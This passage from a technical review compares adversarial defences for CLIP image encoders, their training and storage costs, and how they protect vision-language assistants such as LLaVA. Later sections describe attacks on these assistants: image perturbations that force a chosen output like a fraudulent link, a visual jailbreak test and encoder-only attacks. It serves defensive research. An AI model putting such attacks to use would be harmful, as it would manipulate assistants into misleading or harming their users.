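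PCAM distorts this comparison too. PMG-AFT scores 47.7% on it under attack, while TeCoA scores 20.5%, and this gap accounts for nearly all of PMG-AFT's 1.8-point lead in average robust accuracy.

### ΔCLIP: adversarial training on web-scale data

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder in a few passes over ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that this short fine-tuning is the underlying problem. They suspect it leads to severe overfitting because ImageNet is small and uniform compared with CLIP's original training data. They instead train their encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start.

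The training data come from DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions are the original web text, and a model wrote the other half. The text encoder trains first on clean data and then stays frozen. The image encoder learns from attacked images with CLIP's contrastive loss, as in AdvFLYP. A second loss trains the model to write the caption for each image. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that this loss helped both clean and robust accuracy.

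Attacking billions of images at full resolution would be very expensive, so the training starts with small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image width (pixels) | PGD steps | Training radius | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

That is 5.76 billion images in total, including repeats. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE with two passes over ImageNet, which is about 2.6 million images.

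Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 4/255. They used the same two attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. The last row is an average, calculated from their published figures, over nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, including the four above it. The standard encoder's robust accuracy was zero on every dataset.

| Dataset | Standard: clean (%) | TeCoA: clean / robust at 4/255 (%) | FARE: clean / robust at 4/255 (%) | ΔCLIP: clean / robust at 4/255 (%) |
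|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| StanfordCars | 77.9 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| Flowers102 | 79.2 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| OxfordPets | 93.2 | 76.1 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 50.8 | 92.1 / 78.6 |
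| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
| Average of nine | 72.7 | 47.8 / 23.3 | 56.6 / 23.8 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

ΔCLIP matches the standard encoder's average clean accuracy and has more than twice the robust accuracy of TeCoA or FARE. On StanfordCars, an attack at 4/255 lowers its accuracy by less than 4 points. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's, although TeCoA was trained on that dataset.

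The fine-tuned encoders lose much more accuracy on some datasets than on others, which suggests overfitting. TeCoA's clean accuracy is almost unchanged on ImageNet but drops by 51 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of ImageNet classes, and by 29 on ObjectNet. Schlarmann and colleagues' retrained TeCoA also suggests overfitting, since its large gains on ImageNet brought no robustness on other datasets. The argument is less obvious for FARE because its loss ignores the labels, but FARE could still overfit to the kinds of image in ImageNet, as its EuroSAT result suggests.

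It is unclear how much of ΔCLIP's lead comes from avoiding this overfitting, because the encoders differ in much more than their adversarial training data. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, which is larger than ViT-L/14, and takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Its last training stage used a radius of 8/255, twice that of the other two. It was also trained on about 2,000 times as many attacked images, so the fine-tuned encoders may suffer from too little adversarial training as well as too little variety.

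The original training data also differ, which affects clean accuracy even without any defence. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on another web collection, scores 89.6% on StanfordCars with a ViT-L/14, almost 12 points above OpenAI's encoder. ΔCLIP's 91.7% is therefore not surprising for a model trained on web data. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP scores 46.5%, about the same as ΔCLIP, while OpenAI's encoder scores 70.8%. OpenAI's higher score seems to reflect its particular training data, so ΔCLIP's lower score may not be due to adversarial training.

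Because of these differences, the comparison can't be used to measure how much web-scale data contribute. The differences don't undermine ΔCLIP's main result, that an encoder can have high robust accuracy on many unseen datasets without losing clean accuracy on average. None of the encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet comes close to this combination.

EuroSAT remains the exception. OpenCLIP reaches 62.3% on it, so an encoder can learn to recognise satellite images from web data. After adversarial training on billions of web images, ΔCLIP reaches 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, making it less robust than either fine-tuned encoder.

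## Data, computing time and storage

A defence requires labelled images, training time, storage for each task and sometimes extra computation at inference, when the finished model classifies an image. Prompts take up very little storage, but they save much less training time than their small size suggests, because every attack still has to run through the whole image encoder, whether or not the encoder is frozen.

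### Labelled images

| Method | Images used to train the defence | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 1.28 million (ImageNet) | Class names |
| FARE | 1.28 million (ImageNet) | None |
| PMG-AFT | 100,000 (TinyImageNet) | Class names |
| FAP | 16,000 (16 per ImageNet class) | Class names |
| APT on OxfordPets | 592 (16 per breed), after TeCoA's 1.28 million | Class names |
| ΔCLIP | More than a billion, from the web | Captions |

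APT improves on hand-written prompts with as little as one image per class, so Li and colleagues call it data-efficient, but their robust encoder came from TeCoA training on all of ImageNet. The 592 pet photographs add less than 0.05% to the number of ImageNet images. Anyone who can download a suitable robust encoder needs only the new images, while adapting a version of CLIP without one requires both sets. FAP does not need this adversarial training on ImageNet because it works with the standard encoder.

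Prompt tuning also requires new labelled images for each task. At 16 images per class, 50 tasks of 100 classes each would take 80,000 labelled images. A single fine-tuned encoder needs only the names of the new classes, but it lacks the accuracy gained by training on each task.

### Passes through a frozen encoder

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the image encoder, whether or not the weights will change afterwards.

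Li and colleagues count the cost of APT with $K$ attack steps. The attack takes $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes through the image encoder. Updating the prompt takes one more forward pass through the image encoder, plus one forward and one backward pass through the text encoder. The same count for other methods gives:

| Trained part | Forward passes, image encoder | Backward passes, image encoder | Total for $K=3$ | Total for $K=10$ |
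|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (TeCoA) | $K+1$ | $K+1$ | 8 | 22 |
| Visual prompt | $K+1$ | $K+1$ | 8 | 22 |
| Text prompt (APT) | $K+1$ | $K$ | 7 | 21 |

A 16-vector text prompt is about 10,000 times smaller than the image encoder, but at $K=3$ training only the prompt saves just one pass in eight, the last backward pass. In fine-tuning, that pass takes roughly twice the computation of a normal one because it also computes a gradient for every weight. If a normal pass takes one unit of computation, fine-tuning takes 9 units and APT takes 7. At $K=10$ they take 23 and 21, so freezing the encoder saves a smaller share of the computation when the attack is more thorough.

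This count leaves out the text encoder, which can take more computation than the image encoder. TeCoA runs the text encoder only once, but APT has to run it on every class name at every update. In a ViT-B/32, one text takes about two thirds as much computation as one image. Li and colleagues used batches of 32 images, so each update on ImageNet also needs 1,000 texts. The two text passes then take about as much computation as 42 passes of the image batch, six times as much as the seven image passes. On OxfordPets, with 37 breeds, they take less than two image passes' worth. With many classes and small batches, training a text prompt can therefore take more computation per batch than training the whole image encoder. Li and colleagues stopped at 100 images per class on ImageNet because they lacked the computing power for the full dataset.

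### Storing the attacked images

With a fixed attack prompt, APT can compute each image's perturbation once and store the embedding of the attacked image. At $K=3$, with 200 training epochs, this reduces the number of image-encoder passes per image from 1,400 to 7. Storing 16,000 embeddings of 512 numbers each takes about 33 MB.

AdvPT works this way by design, so it needs no image encoder once the embeddings are stored. Zhang and colleagues argue that visual prompts can't avoid the computation of repeated attacks, which they call "an untenable burden" for models of this kind. Each update to a visual prompt changes the embedding, so the image has to go through the encoder again even if the perturbation is stored.

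Most of the computation that caching removes is needed to make the prompt robust. With a fixed attack prompt, APT loses most of its gain in robust accuracy, as described earlier.

### Measured times for fine-tuning and visual prompts

Wang and colleagues timed both kinds of training on TinyImageNet, using a ViT-B/32 and two RTX 3090 graphics cards:

| Loss | Trained part | Seconds per epoch | Minutes for ten epochs |
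|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Image encoder | 234 | 39 |
| TeCoA | Image encoder | 551 | 92 |
| TeCoA | Visual prompt | 364 | 61 |
| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | 849 | 142 |
| PMG-AFT | Visual prompt | 661 | 110 |

Training the prompt takes 34% less time with TeCoA's loss and 22% less with PMG-AFT's. Either way, it saves about half an hour over the whole training run but greatly reduces accuracy on other datasets, as described earlier.

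The prompt's time saving is surprising because its 100 learned tokens triple the number of tokens in the encoder, which should make each pass require up to three times as much computation. Wang and colleagues don't explain the saving, so it may not appear with other code.

The times also suggest that the training attack had two steps. The paper gives two steps for training and ten for testing in one passage, but ten for both in another. PMG-AFT adds three passes to fine-tuning because its loss sends clean images forward and back through the new encoder and attacked images forward through the standard one. These passes take 298 extra seconds, or about 100 each. At that rate, a ten-step attack alone would take 2,000 seconds per epoch. A two-step attack and an update take six passes, or 600 seconds, close to the measured 551.

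### Where FAP's saving comes from

FAP has the largest reported saving of any prompt method. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the prompt version of TeCoA, training both on ImageNet with one A40 graphics card and testing them on other datasets at a perturbation size of 1/255.

| Method | Training images | Trained parameters | Days | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt version of TeCoA | 16 per class | 0.07 million | 0.65 | 12.97 |
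| Prompt version of TeCoA | All of ImageNet | 0.24 million | 49.9 | 25.21 |
| FAP | 16 per class | 0.42 million | 0.71 | 25.06 |
| FAP | 32 per class | 0.43 million | 1.43 | 25.39 |

FAP trained on 16 images per class reaches almost the same robust accuracy as the older prompt trained on the full dataset, in a seventieth of the time. The saving comes from using less data. The full dataset is 80 times as large, and the older prompt is slightly faster than FAP when both train on 16 images per class. A smaller prompt can't be the reason, because FAP has the most parameters. FAP's design contributes higher accuracy from the same few images.

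The table includes no fine-tuned encoder, so it can't show that prompts take less computing time to train than weights. Wang and colleagues' times allow a rough estimate. ImageNet has 12.8 times as many training images as TinyImageNet, so ten epochs of TeCoA fine-tuning would take about 20 hours on their two cards, or 1.6 days on one, plus some time for the larger image files. Even so, retraining the whole encoder on all of ImageNet might take only about twice as long as training FAP on 1.25% of it, and a small fraction of the 49.9 days.

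That result seems to be due more to slow code than to prompts themselves. At the five epochs Zhou and colleagues used for these tests, 49.9 days is about 0.67 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues' visual prompt needed about 0.007 seconds of graphics-card time per image. The cards are similar in speed, so they can't explain a 90-fold difference. One possible cause is that FAP has to run all 1,000 class names through the text encoder for every small batch, which is unnecessary for a visual prompt with fixed texts.

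### The encoder behind APT, and the cost of ΔCLIP

APT's training time should include the time spent training its robust encoder. The original TeCoA recipe runs for ten epochs on ImageNet with a two-step attack, which takes about 77 million image-encoder passes. Training APT on OxfordPets, with 16 images per breed and 200 epochs, takes about 0.8 million, or 1% as many. For a single task of that size, nearly all the computation therefore goes into the fine-tuning that prompts are supposed to replace. Training the prompts would take as much computation as training their shared encoder only after more than 90 such tasks.

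That fine-tuning takes little compute compared with training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE's two ImageNet epochs take about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Each image needs ten forward-and-backward pairs for the attack and one for the update, so two epochs take about 28 million pairs, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million images.

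ΔCLIP, which has much higher robust accuracy on most new datasets, took far more computation to train than FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained it for about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of 256 Google chips, which comes to about 43,000 chip-hours. Counted the same way as for FARE, the training used 18 billion pairs, more than CLIP's own training. Most of them used images 112 pixels wide, which have a quarter as many squares as images of the usual size. After adjusting for image size, the total is about 260 times FARE's, and the encoder is about twice as large, so ΔCLIP took roughly 500 times as much computation. Few of the many research groups that could run FARE could also train ΔCLIP.

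### Storage for 50 tasks

Suppose a company has 50 classification tasks and uses a CLIP ViT-B/32 model, with each parameter stored in four bytes. The whole model takes up 604 MB, including about 352 MB for the image encoder.

| Arrangement | Stored numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned encoder for all tasks | 151 million | 604 MB |
| One shared encoder and 50 text prompts of 16 vectors | 151.4 million | 606 MB |
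| One shared encoder and 50 FAP prompts | 172 million | 688 MB |
| 50 fine-tuned image encoders | 4.46 billion | 17.9 GB |

Each row includes one copy of the text encoder. Prompts cut storage by a factor of 26 to 29 compared with 50 separate encoders, but add 2 to 84 MB compared with using one encoder for everything.

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are meant to produce a single encoder that works on many tasks, so the first row is the natural comparison for them. The last row applies only if the company fine-tunes again for each task, which it might do for accuracy. In that case, prompts offer some of the same benefit and take up far less space. With the text prompts, the shared encoder would be robust, so this arrangement combines fine-tuning with prompts.

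CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 has 428 million parameters in total, according to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. That is far below the tens or hundreds of billions at which Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning every weight becomes too expensive. Fifty fine-tuned ViT-L/14 image encoders would take about 61 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive, though keeping them all in a graphics card's memory at once would be harder.

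After training, a company can reduce storage further by storing the finished class vectors in place of the text encoder. For 50 tasks of 100 classes each, the vectors take 10 MB, compared with about 250 MB for the text encoder. Most of FAP's parameters also become unnecessary, because they belong to the projection that turns visual tokens into text tokens.

### Extra work at inference

Classifying an image takes the same amount of computation with a fine-tuned encoder as with the original. Text prompts add no computation per image because the class vectors are computed beforehand. Low-rank adapters also add none once $BA$ is added to the frozen weights.

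Visual prompt tokens add computation roughly in proportion to their number. An image in a ViT-B/32 normally takes up 50 tokens, including the class token. FAP adds two tokens in nine of the 12 layers, which increases computation by about 3%. CAPT adds 16 tokens in nine layers, an increase of about 24%. The prompt version of TeCoA adds 200 tokens, which makes the sequence five times as long, and the extra computation would be needed for every image.

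Measured delays can be larger than these counts suggest. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) tests a non-adversarial method that inserts learned vectors at each layer. Classifying one image on an RTX 5090 took 6.96 milliseconds, compared with 3.42 for CLIP without prompts. A few extra tokens shouldn't double the arithmetic, so much of the delay probably comes from other parts of the method or the fixed overhead of extra operations. Processing many images at once would reduce the effect of that overhead.

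The difference grows when one image is used for several tasks. With text prompts, the encoder computes a single embedding, and the company compares it with the class vectors of all 50 tasks. Using a separate visual prompt for each task requires 50 encoder passes per image, as many as with 50 fine-tuned encoders.

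## Using the defended encoder inside larger models

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are assistants that caption images and answer questions about them. They use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so a learned text prompt can't defend them. A retrained image encoder, however, can replace the original without further training. With FARE's encoder, LLaVA keeps most of its quality on clean images and withstands small perturbations far better than with the original, but attacks at 8/255 still do serious damage.

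### What the assistants take from CLIP

CLIP classifies an image from a single embedding, which comes from the class token. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the encoder's outputs for all the tokens. A ViT-L/14 divides a 224-pixel image into 256 squares, each with its own output. LLaVA uses a small projection network to convert these outputs into the kind of vector that its language model, Vicuna, uses for words. OpenFlamingo connects the outputs to its language model, MPT, through added attention layers.

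Let $H(x)$ be the encoder's outputs, $g$ the part that connects them to the language model, and $q$ the user's question. The assistant writes its answer $y$ one token at a time, with probability

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_t p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\; g(H(x)),\; q\big).$$

No class vector appears here, so APT's context vectors have no role. Someone could train a new prompt for the language model, but $H(x)$ would stay the same, so an attacker could still move the image features as far as before.

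Rewording the question has the same limit. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried warning LLaVA that someone might have manipulated the image, and adding random text. With the original encoder, these changes helped only marginally against a strong attack at 8/255.

### Carrying over visual prompts

Visual prompts could work in an assistant because they act on the image or inside the image encoder. A developer would insert the learned tokens into the encoder and pass only the image's outputs to $g$. A pixel prompt would be simpler, since the developer would only have to add it to the image.

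Existing prompts would still need retraining. Zhou and colleagues trained FAP's tokens for a ViT-B/32, whose tokens have 768 numbers, while those in LLaVA's ViT-L/14 have 1,024. FAP's loss also constrains only the class probabilities, whereas $g$ needs inputs like the original encoder's outputs. One solution would be to train the visual tokens with FARE's loss, which keeps attacked embeddings close to the original clean ones, or to retrain $g$ with the prompt in place.

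None of the prompt papers compared here reports such a test. Malik and colleagues note that researchers have studied inference-time visual defences, including prompt tuning, mainly on CLIP classification. In their own LLaVA experiments, they add random noise to the image instead of a learned prompt. The noise greatly improved robustness with the original encoder, even against an attacker who expected it, but they say the benefit doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

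Testing FAP's visual tokens in LLaVA would show whether they can protect image features without FAP's trained class vectors. A failure might only mean that the tokens are incompatible with $g$, so the test would also need a version with $g$ retrained.

### FARE and TeCoA inside LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put their ViT-L/14 encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B without changing anything else. They tested captioning on COCO and Flickr30k using CIDEr, a score that measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100. They also measured question-answering accuracy on VQAv2 and on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images.

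They attacked 500 images per dataset in stages:

1. Run 100 steps of an adaptive version of PGD at low numerical precision, trying several correct captions or answers in turn.
2. Set aside images whose score has already fallen below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining images again at higher precision.
4. For questions, also try to force a fixed wrong answer, such as "Maybe".

The table gives LLaVA's average over the four datasets. It mixes CIDEr with accuracy, so it is useful only for comparing encoders.

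| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA in every column when both train at the same radius. Its lead under attack comes mainly from its higher clean scores. Under attack at 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 keeps 40% of its clean average, and the TeCoA encoder trained at the same radius keeps 43%. In OpenFlamingo, FARE's clean average is also higher than TeCoA's, by 5 to 6 points, but their averages under attack are within 2 points.

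These results are direct evidence that retraining changes how the encoder represents images. Every row uses the same language model and the same component connecting it to the encoder, and there is no class boundary to move, so the gains under attack must come from the image features.

They also show that FARE's robustness extends beyond the class token, the only output its loss uses. Since the same weights process every token, making the class token robust evidently makes the other tokens more robust too.

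### Why TeCoA harms captions more

On clean COCO images, LLaVA scores 115.5 with the original encoder, 109.9 with FARE and 98.4 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Part of the drop comes from incompatibility with LLaVA's projection network, which was trained on the original encoder's unscaled outputs. As described earlier, TeCoA moves the clean embeddings much further from the originals than FARE does, and its loss doesn't constrain their length.

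Training on class names may also remove information that captions need. An encoder can separate ImageNet's classes without recording how many people are in a picture or what they are doing. Given one clean photograph of a busy city street, LLaVA described a crowd standing in a parking lot when it used TeCoA's encoder, but correctly described a busy street with people and cars when it used FARE's.

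Retraining the assistant can make it compatible with a new encoder, but it can't restore information missing from the encoder's output. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around a ViT-B/16 that had learned only from attacked ImageNet images and their labels. Its captions for clean images averaged 54.3 CIDEr, compared with 100.3 with the original CLIP encoder. The ViT-B/16 is also smaller and had no CLIP training, so the labels alone don't explain the gap, but the gap suggests that incompatibility isn't the only problem.

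TeCoA also makes LLaVA more likely to misreport which objects are in an image. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present, LLaVA's F1 score is 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, with FARE and TeCoA again trained at 2/255. Both missed objects and false alarms lower the F1 score.

### Forcing the assistant to write a chosen text

An attacker may want a model to produce a particular output, such as a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six such texts, attacking 25 images for each text and using 10,000 attack steps. They counted an attack as successful only if LLaVA's answer contained the exact text.

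All 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded against the encoders trained at 4/255. The encoders trained at 2/255 resisted every attack at that radius, but at 4/255 five attacks succeeded against TeCoA and three against FARE. Reducing the attack to 500 steps lowered its success rate against the original encoder at 2/255 from 100% to 59.3%.

An attack can lower the quality of a model's answers even when it fails. When Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the test at 4/255 with ten images per text, no attack succeeded against TeCoA or FARE, but LLaVA's captions for the attacked images averaged 80.4 CIDEr with FARE and 65.2 with TeCoA. An assistant trained around ΔCLIP, the encoder they trained on attacked web images, averaged 121.1.

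In a jailbreak test with 40 harmful requests, a perturbation of 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this preliminary test might overestimate robustness.

### Later attacks on FARE

FARE protects less well against attacks that force the model to output a chosen text when the perturbation radius is larger. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that at a radius of 16/255, 65.0% of attacks succeeded against FARE and 26.7% against TeCoA. They suspect that TeCoA does better because the model's answers depend less on the image, which also makes them less useful.

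At 8/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues succeeded in one of 60 attacks on FARE, while Malik and colleagues report that most attacks succeeded. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. They also retrained FARE for images 336 pixels wide, which gives the attacker 2.25 times as many pixel values to change. Either difference could have made their attack stronger.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) disrupts an assistant by attacking only its image encoder. It turns the encoder's outputs for the image patches away from their clean directions, which requires no caption, question or language model. At 8/255, the attack lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 102.4 to 48.6 with FARE and from 88.3 to 25.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

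The choice of tokens matters a great deal. With the original encoder at 4/255, attacking the class token left a COCO score of 25.5, while attacking the image squares left 7.1. Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear projection can't always cancel such an attack. If $W$ is the projection matrix and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ its smallest singular value, then

$$\|\Delta g(H)\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta H\|_F.$$

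Any change in the encoder's outputs therefore reaches the language model if $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is above zero. But the bound may be tiny, and it doesn't show that the answer will change.

Robust encoders can also help attackers. Perturbations that Mei and colleagues made for FARE at 8/255 lowered the score of LLaVA with the original encoder from 115.5 to 38.7. Perturbations made for the original encoder barely affected LLaVA with FARE, which still scored 100.4. This may be because fooling a robust encoder takes larger changes to the features, and other encoders respond to those changes too.

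### Dual adversarial fine-tuning

DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning), a method from July 2026, adds captions to FARE's loss, as QT-AFT does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, compare each attacked image $x'$ with its own caption $c^+$ and with $c^-$, the most similar wrong caption in the batch:

$$L = \max\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(c^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'), \psi(c^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

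If the correct caption scores 0.25 and the wrong one 0.20, the caption term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the correct caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one.

Every method was trained on COCO with perturbations of up to 4/255, and the encoders were tested in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The attacks used 1,000 images per dataset, and the averages cover two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

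| Encoder | Captions: clean / attacked at 4/255 (CIDEr) | Questions: clean / attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.4 / 3.1 | 55.3 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 / 20.9 | 43.0 / 21.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 / 20.0 | 42.5 / 20.9 |
| FARE | 82.7 / 30.6 | 48.1 / 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 / 32.7 | 47.5 / 24.5 |

PMG-AFT does no better than TeCoA overall, probably because it uses the original encoder to guide only the class probabilities, while FARE uses it to guide the whole embedding.

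DAFT's gains over FARE are small and come with some loss of clean performance. Under attack at 4/255, it gains 2.9 CIDEr points on COCO but only 1.2 on Flickr30k. All the methods used COCO images for training, but only DAFT also used their captions, so the COCO result probably overstates its advantage on new data.

The scale of DAFT's two terms may explain why it behaves so much like FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 81.9 for their FARE encoder under attack at 4/255. At a similar distance, DAFT's second term would be about 41, while its caption term cannot exceed 2.2.

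Wang and colleagues also report that replacing captions with class labels lowers the average CIDEr score at 2/255 from 41.5 to 26.3. But the three averages they give for the class-label version are identical to PMG-AFT's, so that version may be PMG-AFT itself, which also replaces FARE's term. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of captions.

### Training the assistant around a robust encoder

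FARE has to stay close to the original encoder so that existing assistants can use it. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits its robustness. They trained LLaVA with an encoder of the same size that, like ΔCLIP, had learned from attacked images and captions at web scale. They then trained the assistant on attacked images too, updating the projection and the language model but not the encoder. The table gives averages for clean images and for a staged attack at 8/255.

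| Encoder | Captions: clean / attacked (CIDEr) | Questions: clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
| Web-scale robust encoder, assistant also trained on attacks | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

The web-scale encoder is much more robust than FARE, and a larger model can't be the reason. But it also had far more training data, so the result doesn't show that closeness to CLIP limits FARE. A fairer test would train FARE on the same web images.

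Training the assistant on attacked images failed with the original encoder. The average CIDEr score for captions of clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the staged attack were zero. This resembles APT's failure on the standard encoder, although here the trainable part included adapters in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The result fits the argument that nothing placed after a frozen encoder can separate images whose reachable sets overlap.

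Malik and colleagues also compared clean and attacked features after the projection. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 (an angle of about 58°) with the original encoder and about 0.95 (about 18°) with the web-scale encoder and adversarially trained assistant. The higher similarity includes the effect of retraining the projection, but it shows that a robust assistant's image features can change little under attack.
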